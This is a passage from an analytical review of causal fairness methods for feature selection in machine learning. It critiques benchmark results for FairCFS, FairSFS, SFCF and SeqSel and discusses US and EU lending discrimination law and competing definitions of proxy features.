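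Spouses of the target matter for prediction. On tables with 200 to 800 features, TabPFN did 10.8 to 20.9 percentage points better with the full blanket than with only the target's parents and children. But FairCFS can keep a spouse after removing the child that made it useful. If sex directly affected the default mark in the earlier credit-file example, FairCFS would drop the mark and keep the bureau's mix-up. Repeating the target's blanket search after the removals would remove such spouses.

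Wan and colleagues tested only simulated tables with numerical targets. They write that real-world validation "remains necessary" and suggest using models of gene regulation and an industrial assembly line.

### Conditional information and the gap between groups

An analyst who doesn't trust a discovered blanket could instead score whole feature sets. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* does this with the conditional mutual information between the target and S given the features X,

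I(Y; S | X) = E[ log ( p(S, Y | X) / (p(S | X) · p(Y | X)) ) ].

It is zero exactly when Y and S are independent given X, and positive otherwise.

The simulation uses 30 independent features. Five affect both group membership and the outcome, eight affect only the outcome, and 17 are noise. Group membership has no effect on the outcome. The researchers kept the other 25 features throughout and added the five common causes one at a time, using 200 simulated datasets of 5,000 records at each step. Once all five are included, the true amount of information that group membership adds about the outcome is zero.

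With 5,000 records, the main estimator was too high by only 0.0006 on average, but a test meant to give false alarms 5 percent of the time gave them in 9 percent of the datasets. A simpler estimator averaged −0.0186, although the quantity can't be negative, and its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only 3 percent of the time. So even with this many records, whether a feature set seems to pass can depend on the choice of estimator.

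The design also shows why this measure is a poor guide to which features are fair. Without the five common causes, the remaining features are unrelated to group membership, so any model that uses only them gives the two groups the same average prediction. The information is still positive, because the outcome depends on group membership given those features. With all five included, the information is zero, but an accurate model gives the groups different average predictions, because each common cause pushes group membership and the outcome in the same direction. Minimising the information would therefore mean choosing the feature set that produces this difference.

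FairCFS would make the opposite choice and drop all five features because they are parents of S. Counterfactual fairness allows either choice, since S affects none of the features. In the lending chain, the information given income is also zero, even though sex does cause the gap in approval rates there. The paper itself notes that a large parity gap can exist when the information is zero.

### Graphs learned from real data

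Random graphs may not resemble the processes behind real records, so Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, built simulations from six real datasets. For each dataset, they learned a partially directed graph, listed the graphs compatible with it, and fitted equations to each of those graphs. They generated new data from these equations and discarded records that differed too much from the originals. They then searched for two similar simulated datasets in which the same practice, such as dropping S, had different effects on fairness.

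They measured fairness by the equal opportunity difference, the gap between the groups in how often people with a good outcome get a favourable prediction. The table shows how much this gap changed with logistic regression in the two most contrasting simulations for each dataset. Positive numbers mean the gap grew. The selection method in the third column keeps the 10% of features most closely associated with the target, here one or two. In the last column, the researchers also raised the share of good outcomes.

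| Dataset | Dropping S | Keeping the top tenth of features | Dropping S, shifted outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | −0.01 and −0.47 | +0.29 and −0.44 | +0.24 and −0.26 |
| COMPAS | −0.02 and −0.12 | +0.08 and −0.07 | +0.09 and −0.02 |
| Bank marketing | 0.00 and −0.36 | +0.96 and −0.06 | +0.12 and −0.06 |
| Law school | −0.04 and −0.10 | +0.06 and −0.02 | +0.03 and +0.01 |
| School pupils | −0.02 and −0.05 | +0.02 and −0.03 | +0.01 and −0.01 |
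| Heart disease | −0.18 and −0.55 | +0.06 and −0.33 | +0.16 and −0.02 |

Without a shift, dropping S never widened the gap in these results, although the paper's text describes an increase of 0.09 on the Adult data that doesn't match its table. After the shift, dropping S widened the gap in at least one simulation of every dataset. Selecting features by their association with the target could widen or narrow the gap even without a shift. On the original datasets, none of the practices changed the gap by more than 0.09, so a test on a single dataset can make a practice look more dependable than it is.

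Some of the largest improvements are misleading, because a model can have almost no gap if it gives almost nobody a favourable prediction. When dropping sex reduced the gap by 0.47 on simulated Adult data, the F1 score fell by 0.65, and for heart disease it fell by 0.78. The search also looks for extreme cases, so its results don't show how a practice usually performs.

The direction of the arrows probably doesn't explain the contrasts either. Graphs that imply the same independences can usually produce the same data, and the equal opportunity difference depends only on the data. The contrasts must then come mostly from the equations and weights that the researchers fitted. In the bank data, for instance, two simulations used the same graph with different weights, and another selection method widened the gap by 0.29 in one and narrowed it by 0.01 in the other.

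For the same reason, this measure can't detect unfairness that depends on the direction of an arrow, as in the earlier example of religion and place of origin. Monjezi and colleagues have equations for every variable, so they could change S and measure how the predictions change, but they report only the gap.

### The missing test of the two-blanket rules

None of these five studies measures how much S affects the predictions of a model built with FairCFS, FairSFS or SFCF. The setup of Zuo and colleagues would need only small changes to do so:

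1. Draw random graphs and structural equations, some in which S has no causes and some in which it does.
2. Apply each two-blanket rule with the true blankets and perfect independence tests. For comparison, also use all features except S, the full blanket of the target, and the true non-descendants of S.
3. Train the same kind of model on each set of features.
4. Change S for every simulated person, keep their background factors, recompute their features, and compare the two predictions.
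5. Repeat the selection with blankets and tests estimated from 400, 1,000 and 10,000 records.

Comparing steps 2 and 5 would separate the unfairness that a rule permits by design from the unfairness caused by errors in the data analysis. In step 4, the researcher must let the members of MB(S) respond to the change in S, or every model that leaves out S would score zero. The researcher could test SeqSel in the same experiment by declaring some features admissible and holding only those fixed, as in the fairness penalty of *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs*.

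If all the equations are linear, the effect doesn't even need to be simulated. A change of one unit in S changes the prediction by

Σⱼ wⱼ · τⱼ,

where wⱼ is the model's weight on feature j and τⱼ is the total effect of S on that feature. To find τⱼ, multiply the weights of the arrows along each directed path from S to the feature and add up the products.

For example, take the lending chain and let occupation also affect repayment directly. Treat occupation as a pay grade and repayment as a numerical score, and let every arrow have weight 1:

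Z = S + U_Z,
X = Z + U_X,
Y = X + Z + U_Y.

Half the people have S = 1 and half have S = 0, and each background factor has variance 1. MB(Y) contains occupation and income, and MB(S) contains only occupation. The table gives the results for linear regression with unlimited data.

| Rule | Features | Weight on income | Effect of S on the prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full blanket of the target | occupation, income | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
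| FairCFS | income | 1.56 | 1.56 | 1.25 |
| SFCF-RI | none | – | 0 | 2.65 |

When FairCFS removes occupation, the weight on income rises, so the effect of sex on the prediction falls by only 22 percent, while the error rises by 25 percent. SFCF-RI removes the whole effect and all the predictive power. So does a model restricted to non-descendants of S, because income and occupation are both descendants of S.

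Different weights would give different figures, and the experiment would show how these figures vary across many graphs. Results for graphs in which S has causes should be reported separately, because FairCFS can also drop harmless features in those graphs, and an average over all graphs would hide this.

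## Experiments on benchmark datasets

Researchers have also tested FairCFS, FairSFS, SFCF, SeqSel and GrpSel on records of real people. These records have no known causal graph, so researchers can't measure the effect of S on the predictions. They instead compare predictions between groups, and look for rules that bring them closer together without making the model much less accurate.

### FairCFS on seven datasets

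Ling and colleagues tested FairCFS on seven public datasets. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes the tasks and collection dates.

| Dataset | Task: predict | Sensitive attribute | Records | Collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | good or bad credit risk | age | 1,000 | 1973–75 |
| COMPAS | rearrest within two years | gender | 6,172 | 2013–14 |
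| Credit | default on a credit card next month | gender | 30,000 | 2005 |
| Law | passing the bar exam | race | 20,798 | 1991 |
| Oulad | passing an Open University course | gender | 21,562 | 2013–14 |
| Maths pupils | final grade of at least 10 | gender | 395 | 2005–06 |
| Portuguese pupils | final grade of at least 10 | gender | 649 | 2005–06 |

Six of the eight comparison methods were ordinary Markov blanket algorithms, such as MMMB and HITON-MB, that do not account for fairness. The other two were SeqSel and Auto, the latter of which builds a feature set step by step and scores it on both accuracy and fairness. The researchers used each set of selected features to train three classifiers: logistic regression, naive Bayes and k-nearest neighbours, which predicts the most common outcome among the most similar records. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts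 and tests a model on each part after training it on the other nine.

The experiments used two measures of fairness. The parity gap is the difference between two groups in how often the model predicts the positive outcome. The predictive equality gap is the difference in their false positive rates, the share of people with a negative outcome for whom the model predicts a positive one.

On COMPAS with logistic regression, FairCFS had a parity gap of 0.035, against 0.20 to 0.24 for the six plain blanket methods, but its accuracy was about ten percentage points lower (0.572 against about 0.677). Averaged over all seven datasets, FairCFS was about 2.5 percentage points less accurate than HITON-MB. Ling and colleagues describe the two methods' accuracy as comparable.

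### Zero gaps and the majority class

On Credit, Law and Oulad, FairCFS with logistic regression had gaps of 0.0000 on both fairness measures. A model that gives everyone the same answer would also have no gap. If it always predicts the more common outcome, it is right as often as that outcome occurs, which can be calculated from the class counts reported by Le Quy and colleagues.

| Dataset | Share of the more common outcome | Accuracy, FairCFS | Accuracy, plain blankets | Parity gap, FairCFS | Parity gap, plain blankets |
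|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.7000 | 0.6980 | 0.7240–0.7290 | 0.0117 | 0.1078–0.2573 |
| COMPAS | 0.5455 | 0.5722 | 0.6762–0.6775 | 0.0353 | 0.2033–0.2409 |
| Credit | 0.7788 | 0.7788 | 0.8060–0.8070 | 0.0000 | 0.0257–0.0356 |
| Law | 0.8897 | 0.8897 | 0.8917–0.8921 | 0.0000 | 0.0055–0.0093 |
| Oulad | 0.6797 | 0.6796 | 0.6859–0.6869 | 0.0000 | 0.0063–0.0132 |
| Maths pupils | 0.6711 | 0.9189 | 0.9112–0.9188 | 0.1356 | 0.1298–0.1439 |
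| Portuguese pupils | 0.8459 | 0.9275 | 0.9213–0.9276 | 0.0565 | 0.0597–0.0854 |

On all three datasets with zero gaps, accuracy is within 0.0001 of the share of the more common outcome, so the models almost certainly predicted that every client would pay, every law graduate would pass the bar and every student would pass the course.

The parity gaps of 0.0000 also suggest that the model predicted default for no one. Each tenth of the Credit data contains about 1,189 men and 1,811 women. If the model had predicted default for just one client in one tenth, the average gap would have rounded to 0.0001. A model that predicted default for some clients could have shown 0.0000 only if the predicted default rates for men and women matched almost exactly in every tenth.

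FairCFS may still have selected some features on these datasets. Logistic regression normally predicts default only when it estimates a probability above one half, and just 22 percent of the Credit clients defaulted. A model that estimates a 30 percent risk for every man and 10 percent for every woman would predict that everyone will pay, so both gaps would be zero. But a bank that turned away anyone with a risk above 25 percent would reject all the men and none of the women. Comparing the groups' average estimated probabilities would reveal the difference. Ling and colleagues report neither these averages nor the features that FairCFS selected.

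The competing methods sometimes gave constant predictions too. With logistic regression, SeqSel matched FairCFS's accuracy and zero gaps on Credit, and Auto matched them on Law. Constant predictions lost little accuracy on Law and Oulad, where the best plain blanket method beat them by only 0.2 and 0.7 percentage points.

The other classifiers did no better. FairCFS has 15 results on the five larger datasets, one per dataset and classifier. Only two, COMPAS with logistic regression and with naive Bayes, beat the constant answer. Ling and colleagues count FairCFS's accuracy of 0.886 on Law with k-nearest neighbours as a success, since no other method was more accurate, but predicting that everyone passes would have scored 0.890. On Credit with k-nearest neighbours, FairCFS had an accuracy of 0.368 and a parity gap of only 0.010. Ling and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the number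 of features FairCFS removed because they were directly linked to gender. The small gap means only that the model was about equally likely to predict default for men and women.

COMPAS is therefore the only one of the larger datasets on which FairCFS clearly had some predictive power and also reduced a large gap. Even there, a simple lottery would do about as well on these measures. The lottery would use the predictions of STMB, the plain blanket method with the smallest parity gap on COMPAS, for a random 20 percent of defendants and predict no rearrest for everyone else. Its expected accuracy is 0.572, the same as for FairCFS. It shrinks both of STMB's gaps to a fifth of their size, giving a parity gap of 0.041 and a predictive equality gap of 0.031, compared with 0.035 and 0.048 for FairCFS.

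These differences are too small to show which is fairer. Each COMPAS test set contains only about 118 women. If a model predicted rearrest for 30 percent of both sexes overall, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.04. A selection rule that examines two Markov blankets ought to do clearly better than random decisions.

### Small samples

On the two pupil datasets, FairCFS and the plain blanket methods were about 92 percent accurate with logistic regression, while Auto and SeqSel scored between 81 and 88 percent. The scores are high because the features include the pupils' second-period grades, which Le Quy and colleagues found to have a correlation above 0.9 with the final grade. FairCFS made little difference to the parity gap on either dataset. On the maths data, its predictive equality gap was wider than that of the plain methods, at 0.144 against 0.087.

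Ling and colleagues attribute the weaker results to unreliable independence tests in small samples. The fairness measures are also unreliable in samples this small. A tenth of the maths data contains about 20 pupils of each sex. If a model predicted a passing grade for 67 percent of boys and 67 percent of girls overall, the average parity gap over the ten parts would still be about 0.12. FairCFS and the plain blanket methods had gaps between 0.13 and 0.14, so we can't tell from these data whether any of them treated boys and girls differently.

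The predictive equality gap is even noisier because it uses only the pupils who failed, about six or seven of each sex in each part. One wrong prediction can move the gap in that part by 0.15, and about four pupils could account for the difference between 0.087 and 0.144.

### FairSFS and its rankings

Duan and colleagues tested FairSFS on the same seven datasets, with the same classifiers and measures, and compared it with Auto, SeqSel and four streaming methods that ignore fairness. With logistic regression on COMPAS, FairSFS had a parity gap of 0.018 and an accuracy of 0.571. On Credit and Law, both gaps were again zero. Its accuracy on Credit was 0.7788, which a classifier would also get by giving the same answer in every case. For Law, one table lists an accuracy of 0.8898, again practically what a constant answer would get, but another lists 0.8921 for what should be the same model.

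The COMPAS result looks less impressive beside that of SAOLA, a streaming method that removes redundant features and does not use S. With logistic regression, SAOLA had a predictive equality gap of 0.055, against 0.046 for FairSFS. Its parity gap was wider, at 0.072, but it was nine percentage points more accurate.

Duan and colleagues also ranked FairSFS and the four streaming methods on each of 21 results (seven datasets with three classifiers each), giving the fairest method a rank of 5, and compared the average ranks. On the parity gap, FairSFS averaged 4.48 and the next best method, OCFSSF, averaged 3.10. This difference of 1.38 is statistically significant, since it exceeds the 1.33 their test requires. On predictive equality, the average ranks were 4.19 and 3.19, and the difference of 1.00 isn't significant, although Duan and colleagues describe FairSFS as significantly better than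 its competitors. Against SeqSel, the difference on the parity gap was 0.69, just short of the 0.72 required for that comparison.

The threshold of 1.33 assumes that the 21 results are independent, but three classifiers trained on the same features from the same data are likely to behave alike. If each of the seven datasets counted once, the threshold would be 2.31, and with the same average ranks FairSFS wouldn't differ significantly from any of the four streaming methods. The ranks also favor constant predictions, because these have a gap of zero, the smallest possible.

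The data behind the ranks may also contain an error. For O-DC, one of the streaming methods, the paper lists the same seven parity gaps for naive Bayes and k-nearest neighbours, although the accuracies differ. One row is probably a copy of the other.

Duan and colleagues also don't report how FairSFS performs when the same columns arrive in a different order. This matters because the order can change which features this streaming method selects.

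### SFCF on five datasets

Zhang and colleagues tested the three variants of SFCF on five datasets, using logistic regression, and averaged the results over five runs. They measured fairness by the equalized-odds gap, which is the larger of the predictive equality gap and the corresponding gap among people with a positive outcome.

Their tables label the datasets D1 to D5. Judging by the number of features and the accuracies, D1 is Adult, D2 is probably COMPAS and D4 is probably Credit, although the text seems to describe D2 as the credit card data. Each cell in the table below gives the accuracy followed by the equalized-odds gap. Reweighting, an older method, gives some training records more weight than others to weaken the link between S and the outcome.

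| Method | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | D5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.849 / 0.115 | 0.679 / 0.246 | 0.770 / 0.287 | 0.806 / 0.044 | 0.856 / 0.421 |
| Dropping S | 0.848 / 0.095 | 0.680 / 0.236 | 0.736 / 0.087 | 0.806 / 0.026 | 0.855 / 0.311 |
| Reweighting | 0.841 / 0.079 | 0.658 / 0.089 | 0.711 / 0.229 | 0.793 / 0.041 | 0.827 / 0.130 |
| SFCF-RI | 0.805 / 0.035 | 0.550 / 0.087 | 0.739 / 0.077 | 0.805 / 0.026 | 0.832 / 0.455 |
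| SFCF-AD1 | 0.805 / 0.035 | 0.550 / 0.087 | 0.725 / 0.061 | 0.804 / 0.028 | 0.858 / 0.307 |
| SFCF-AD2 | 0.806 / 0.036 | 0.576 / 0.178 | 0.720 / 0.070 | 0.806 / 0.029 | 0.861 / 0.292 |

The Adult result is the best evidence on real data for any of the two-blanket rules. SFCF-RI reduced the gap from 0.115 to 0.035 with 4 of the 14 features. Its accuracy fell from 0.849 to 0.805, still well above the 0.752 of a constant prediction. It also did better than a lottery that uses the model without S for 55 percent of people and predicts a low income for the rest, which would have the same accuracy as SFCF-RI but a gap of about 0.052. This advantage isn't certain, because the gap for SFCF-RI had a standard deviation of 0.021 over the five runs.

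On D2, SFCF-RI and SFCF-AD1 kept one feature on average and had an accuracy of 0.550. If D2 is COMPAS, always predicting the more common class would give an accuracy of about 0.545. Reweighting reached nearly the same gap with an accuracy of 0.658. SFCF-AD2 added a second feature, which raised the accuracy by 2.6 percentage points but doubled the gap. On this dataset, it is hard to defend Zhang and colleagues' claim that this variant's harm to fairness is acceptable.

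Averaged over the five datasets, SFCF-AD1 reduced the gap by 53 percent compared with using all features. Much of this reduction came from leaving out S. Compared with leaving out only S, SFCF-AD1 reduced the gap by 31 percent, and nearly two thirds of that came from D2, where the model barely predicted anything. On D4 and D5, the two methods had almost the same gap. In the paper's tests, SFCF-AD1 had a significantly smaller gap than the model that left out only S on two datasets and significantly lower accuracy on three.

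On D5, the basic variant widened the gap from 0.421 to 0.455. The theory guarantees demographic parity, not equal error rates, so this result doesn't contradict it. With only two of the 123 features remaining, the model may also have been too crude to predict equally well for both groups. SFCF-AD1, which uses replacement features, reduced the gap to 0.307 and also raised accuracy.

SFCF is also fast. It took between one and four seconds on D5, while FairExp, a competing method that constructs new features, took more than seven days.

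### SeqSel and GrpSel with declared features

Galhotra and colleagues had to declare admissible features for each dataset before running their algorithms. Their data included two versions of MEPS, a survey of medical expenditure, with 7,915 training records and 3,100 test records. The task was to predict the number of hospital visits, which health services sometimes use to help identify who needs care at home.

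Conditional mutual information measures how much information S adds about the recorded outcome Y, and about the prediction Ŷ, once the admissible features are known. The predictions in the last column use the features that GrpSel selected.

| Dataset | Sensitive attribute | Declared admissible | Information about Y | Information about Ŷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEPS (1) | race | arthritis diagnosis | 0.015 | 0.0 |
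| MEPS (2) | race | arthritis diagnosis, mental health | 0.014 | 0.0 |
| German | age | account status | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| COMPAS | race | prior convictions, age, severity of charge | 0.01 | 0.0 |
| Adult | gender | working hours, occupation, age, education | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Galhotra and colleagues conclude that the predictions are independent of S on every dataset, but on Adult a third of the original information remains.

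The researchers also compared the accuracy and error rates of the resulting models with those of other methods. The model with all features was the most accurate and had the widest gap in error rates. The model with only the admissible features was fair but much less accurate. SeqSel and GrpSel were nearly as accurate as the full model and had a smaller gap. Their accuracy was 0.83 to 0.84 on MEPS and 0.73 to 0.76 on German, and it stayed in these ranges when they varied the threshold of the independence tests from 0.01 to 0.05. A method that first learned the whole causal graph was less accurate than both and had a wider gap.

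These results are more encouraging than those for FairCFS, but they don't fully test the theory. Some of the features from phase two influenced the trained models' predictions. The fairness proof covers such features only if the model ignores them, so it doesn't apply to these models. The researchers also added columns computed from existing ones. A column that is an exact function of others violates faithfulness, which the proof assumes.

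They justify using error rates by arguing that causal fairness implies group fairness. This is wrong when S influences the admissible features. In the simplified Berkeley example, a model based on department is fair if department is admissible, yet it admits 50 percent of men and 30 percent of women. Galhotra and colleagues report a similar case on COMPAS, where an admissible feature was correlated with race and affected the fairness of the classifier. Someone who accepts prior convictions as a basis for the prediction has no reason to count the resulting part of the gap against the algorithm.

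The same problem makes it hard to compare FairCFS with SeqSel. In the runs by Ling and colleagues, SeqSel had an accuracy of 0.630 and a parity gap of 0.104 on COMPAS, both higher than FairCFS's. But they don't list the features they declared admissible for SeqSel, so a reader can't tell how much of the gap came through admissible features. On German, SeqSel's accuracy in their runs was only 0.698, lower than that of a constant prediction and lower than in the original paper.

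Duan and colleagues' experiments don't settle the matter. Almost all of their SeqSel figures are identical to those of Ling and colleagues, and Zhaolong Ling is an author of both papers, so the figures probably come from the same runs.

### What a gap can show

Parity gaps and error-rate gaps measure associations between S and the predictions, whereas K-fairness and counterfactual fairness concern what would happen if S changed. The gaps can't be used to detect unfairness that depends on the direction of an arrow, as in the example of religion and place of origin.

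The size of a gap therefore can't prove that a causal guarantee holds or that it has failed. The gaps are still worth measuring, because people may object to unequal treatment whatever its cause. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* also gives a reason to think that narrow gaps and causal guarantees often occur together. But the experiments with FairCFS can't confirm its fairness theorem, which concerns interventions.

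*On the Correlation between Individual Fairness and Predictive Accuracy in Probabilistic Models* (2025) uses directed graphs to measure how much predictions vary with private features, but describes the analysis as purely correlational and warns against treating changes in those features as interventions.

The meaning of predictive equality also depends on which outcome counts as positive. Le Quy and colleagues code default as the positive outcome for Credit and passing the bar exam as the positive outcome for Law. A false positive on Credit is a reliable client who is predicted to default, so predictive equality compares how often this harmful mistake happens to men and women. A false positive on Law is a graduate who is predicted to pass but fails, and this mistake may well help the graduate. A model that predicts a pass for everyone is wrong about every graduate who fails in both groups,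 so its predictive equality gap is zero.

The published tables would be much easier to interpret if they included a constant answer and a model without S for comparison, and reported how often each model predicts the positive outcome. They could also report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy among people with positive outcomes and the accuracy among people with negative outcomes. A constant answer always scores 0.5 on this measure, so the models on Credit, Law and Oulad would have stood out immediately.

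### The choice of S and the missing graph

The papers also treat different features as sensitive. On COMPAS, Ling and colleagues used gender as S, while Galhotra and colleagues used race, which is the usual choice for these data and the reason they became well known. The FairCFS result on COMPAS is therefore not evidence about the racial disparity. Galhotra and colleagues treated age as sensitive on German but as admissible on COMPAS and Adult.

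A feature selection rule that prevents discrimination by one attribute can still allow it by another. In the German data, 42.1 percent of people aged 25 or under were bad credit risks, compared with 27.2 percent of older people. The figures were 35.2 percent for women and 27.7 percent for men. The original data combine sex and marital status in one column. When age is the sensitive attribute S, a selection rule treats that column like any other feature, and the published gaps don't show whether the model discriminates by sex.

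*Testing for Causal Fairness* (2025) recommends choosing sensitive attributes by asking whether an attribute should be considered, not whether it is actually relevant. That seems right, since a strong statistical link between an attribute and the outcome doesn't determine whether a decision-maker may use it.

Learning a graph from the benchmark data doesn't provide the missing causal knowledge. Le Quy and colleagues learned a network for each dataset, forcing the target to have no children. In the network for Adult, an arrow runs from sex to race. Sex doesn't cause race, so the arrow must reflect something else, such as who was included in the data, how the researchers grouped the values, or how the algorithm chooses directions. The network for German links sex and age directly, and a causal effect between them is just as implausible.

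Estimated effects may still help explain what a selection rule did. In the Law data, *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) found that, among the features directly related to race, the law school admission test score had by far the strongest estimated causal link with it, at 4.75. The next highest was a measure of class rank, at 2.29. If FairCFS also found a direct link between race and the test score, it would have dropped the score, which could be one reason why its model predicted a pass for everyone.

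Simulations are still needed despite recent work. Chikahara evaluated a method with admissible features on synthetic data, choosing three binary children of the sensitive variables at random as the admissible ones, but had to leave out one existing method because its public code doesn't support admissible features. Monjezi and colleagues included real training data in their study of feature selection, but the methods they tested select features only by their relation to the target and don't search for the Markov blanket of S.

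## Legal and ethical arguments over which features are admissible

Even with better benchmarks and a known causal graph, a lender would not know which effects of S are acceptable. The lending chain and the earlier chain from race to bank-branch distance can have the same probabilities, so an algorithm that uses only those probabilities must treat income and branch distance alike. A person might accept one and object to the other, but the algorithm can't make that distinction unless someone specifies what the columns mean.

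Data can still correct a judgement that rests on a factual mistake. If people accept a feature because they think it predicts repayment, data showing that it doesn't would remove their reason for accepting it.

### Who declares the admissible set

Salimi and colleagues treat the admissible set as an input that depends on the application, and so do Galhotra and colleagues. Ling and colleagues object that people choose these sets without clear criteria and that different choices give different results.

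The objection that results change is weak, because the results also change with the choice of S, which FairCFS users make by hand.

The lack of criteria is a more serious problem, partly because the people who decide which features are admissible may have a stake in the outcome. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra point out in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (2022) that one could claim a business need for any feature that improves predictions. A lender could then declare every useful feature admissible.

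FairCFS doesn't solve this problem, because the Markov blanket of the sensitive attribute S acts as an admissible set that nobody has declared or defended. SeqSel at least lets people list only the features they are prepared to defend. An organisation could also require a written reason for each declared feature and let outsiders challenge it.

A declared set has another weakness, which is that it puts no limit on how much influence may pass through an admissible feature. Grabowicz and colleagues give an example in which loan clerks set interest rates by salary and race:

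rate = β₀ − salary − race,

where race is positive for White applicants and negative for others. The clerks ignore postcodes, but the wealth of an applicant's postcode has a correlation r with race. Salary is unrelated to both. If an analyst deletes race and fits a linear model to the clerks' decisions, with race and postcode wealth on the same scale, the result is

rate = β₀ − salary − r · postcode wealth.

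The model now charges people in poorer postcodes more, which none of the clerks did. If someone has declared postcode admissible, perhaps because it is related to property values, the model still counts as justifiably fair. Grabowicz and colleagues would remove race while keeping the influence of every other feature at its original level, which in this example gives β₀ − salary.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

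Discrimination law offers some of the criteria that Ling and colleagues find missing. American lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, in which a decision-maker uses a protected attribute such as race, from disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group. The corresponding European terms are direct and indirect discrimination.

According to *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025), the lending rules then in force let a lender defend a practice with a disparate impact if it met a legitimate business need, unless a less harmful practice could reasonably meet that need. The paper compares a model that relies heavily on postcode with one that uses credit scores and has a weaker link to race. If the two cost about the same to use, the lender has good reason to choose the credit-score model.

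Plečko and Bareinboim translate these doctrines into causal paths. The table applies their approach to lending.

| Legal idea | Causal counterpart | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment | a direct path from S to the decision | a higher income requirement for women |
| Disparate impact | an indirect or spurious path that no business need justifies | a score based on distance to a branch |
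| Business necessity | an indirect or spurious path that a business need justifies | a score based on income |

An analyst can then measure how much of a gap comes from each kind of path, but somebody still has to decide which features the business needs. According to Grabowicz and colleagues, legal texts usually specify which attributes must not influence a decision, while the permitted relationships are worked out case by case. They cite research in which people tended to consider a feature fair if it reflected a choice, such as an applicant's choice of department at Berkeley.

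The translation is imperfect. Plečko and Bareinboim note that a plaintiff must show a strong causal connection between the challenged practice and the disparity. This requirement concerns the effect of the lender's practice, and S itself need not be a cause. In the earlier example of religion and place of origin, a model based on origin is counterfactually fair but approves far more people of one religion than of the other. A court could treat that gap as a disparate impact whether religion affects origin or origin affects religion.

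The business defence also differs from a fixed list of admissible features because it depends on which alternatives are available. In the example with two blankets, the contract code and the pension column predict repayment equally well, but only the contract code is related to sex. A lender would find it hard to defend using the contract code while the pension column was available, but its defence would be much stronger if it had never recorded pensions.

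### US and EU law in late 2026

The main US law on discrimination in lending is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974. For decades, the regulation that implements it, Regulation B, recognised disparate impact under the name "effects test". On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, removed that test. According to the summary in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the new rule also states that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, according to GAO's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026).

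The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under employment law and the Fair Housing Act, but has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) permits them. In its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB argues that ECOA lacks the language about effects found in those laws. The old regulation relied instead on ECOA's legislative history, including a 1976 Senate report that said courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices.

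Two lawsuits challenge the change. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued in Washington in May. They didn't ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments run until January 12, 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed the other suit on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026).

Disparate impact still matters for many US lenders. Home loans also fall under the Fair Housing Act, and the CFPB's new rule is expected to matter most for credit cards, personal loans and some car and business loans, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). The federal housing department has had its own disparate-impact regulations since 2013 (HUD, 2026), but it has proposed repealing them and leaving the standard to the courts, according to Consumer Financial Services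 Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026). State laws also still apply. In September, fourteen state attorneys general said they would continue to enforce civil rights protections, including in lending, according to Smith's *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026).

In the European Union, legislation itself defines indirect discrimination, so an agency can't remove the definition by changing a regulation. Under the Racial Equality Directive (Council Directive 2000/43/EC), a neutral-looking practice is indirect discrimination if it puts people of a given racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Directive 2004/113/EC applies the same test to sex in access to goods and services, including loans.

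European law also forbids some predictive features. In 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on actuarial data. In guidelines on the ruling, the European Commission explained that insurers could still use features correlated with sex, as long as these were risk factors in their own right. A car insurer may consider engine size, for example, even if men tend to drive more powerful cars.

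### Competing definitions of a proxy

Under the new US rule, an ECOA claim has to be based on disparate treatment. That makes it more important to know when using a neutral-looking feature amounts to using race or sex. People often call such a feature a proxy but disagree about what the word means.

The broadest definition of a proxy covers any feature statistically related to a protected attribute. SFCF in effect uses this definition, because it treats every feature associated with S as inadmissible. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022), in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, write that the history of ECOA and its enforcement generally supports the use of such features. SFCF is therefore stricter than US lending law was even before the 2026 rule.

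A narrower definition comes from Robert Avery and colleagues at the Federal Reserve. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, presents it as a causal graph. A feature X is a proxy for S if it is associated with S and its association with the outcome flows entirely through S, which implies

X ⊥ Y | S.

X isn't a proxy for S if it still helps to predict Y among people with the same S, even if X and S are strongly associated. This criterion is close to the European Commission's idea of a risk factor in its own right.

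We can compare the definitions by adding a first name to the lending chain. As before, half the people are men and each variable copies the previous one with probability 0.9. The name also copies sex with probability 0.9 and affects nothing else. Among men, 1 is the more common value.

| Feature | Men among people with value 1 | Men who repay, value 1 | Men who repay, value 0 | Related to sex | Proxy in the Federal Reserve sense |
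|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First name | 90% | 75.6% | 75.6% | Yes | Yes |
| Occupation | 90% | 82% | 18% | Yes | No |
| Income | 82% | 90% | 10% | Yes | No |

The definitions give the same result for the first name but different results for income. SFCF would drop income because men earn more, but a lender may use it under the Federal Reserve definition because it predicts repayment among men and among women.

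A lender who accepts the narrower definition doesn't need the blanket of S if the data are faithful and Y has no children, as is usual when considering a new application. Every member of MB(Y) is then a parent of Y, and parents depend on Y even when S is held fixed. So apart from S itself, MB(Y) contains no proxies in the Federal Reserve sense.

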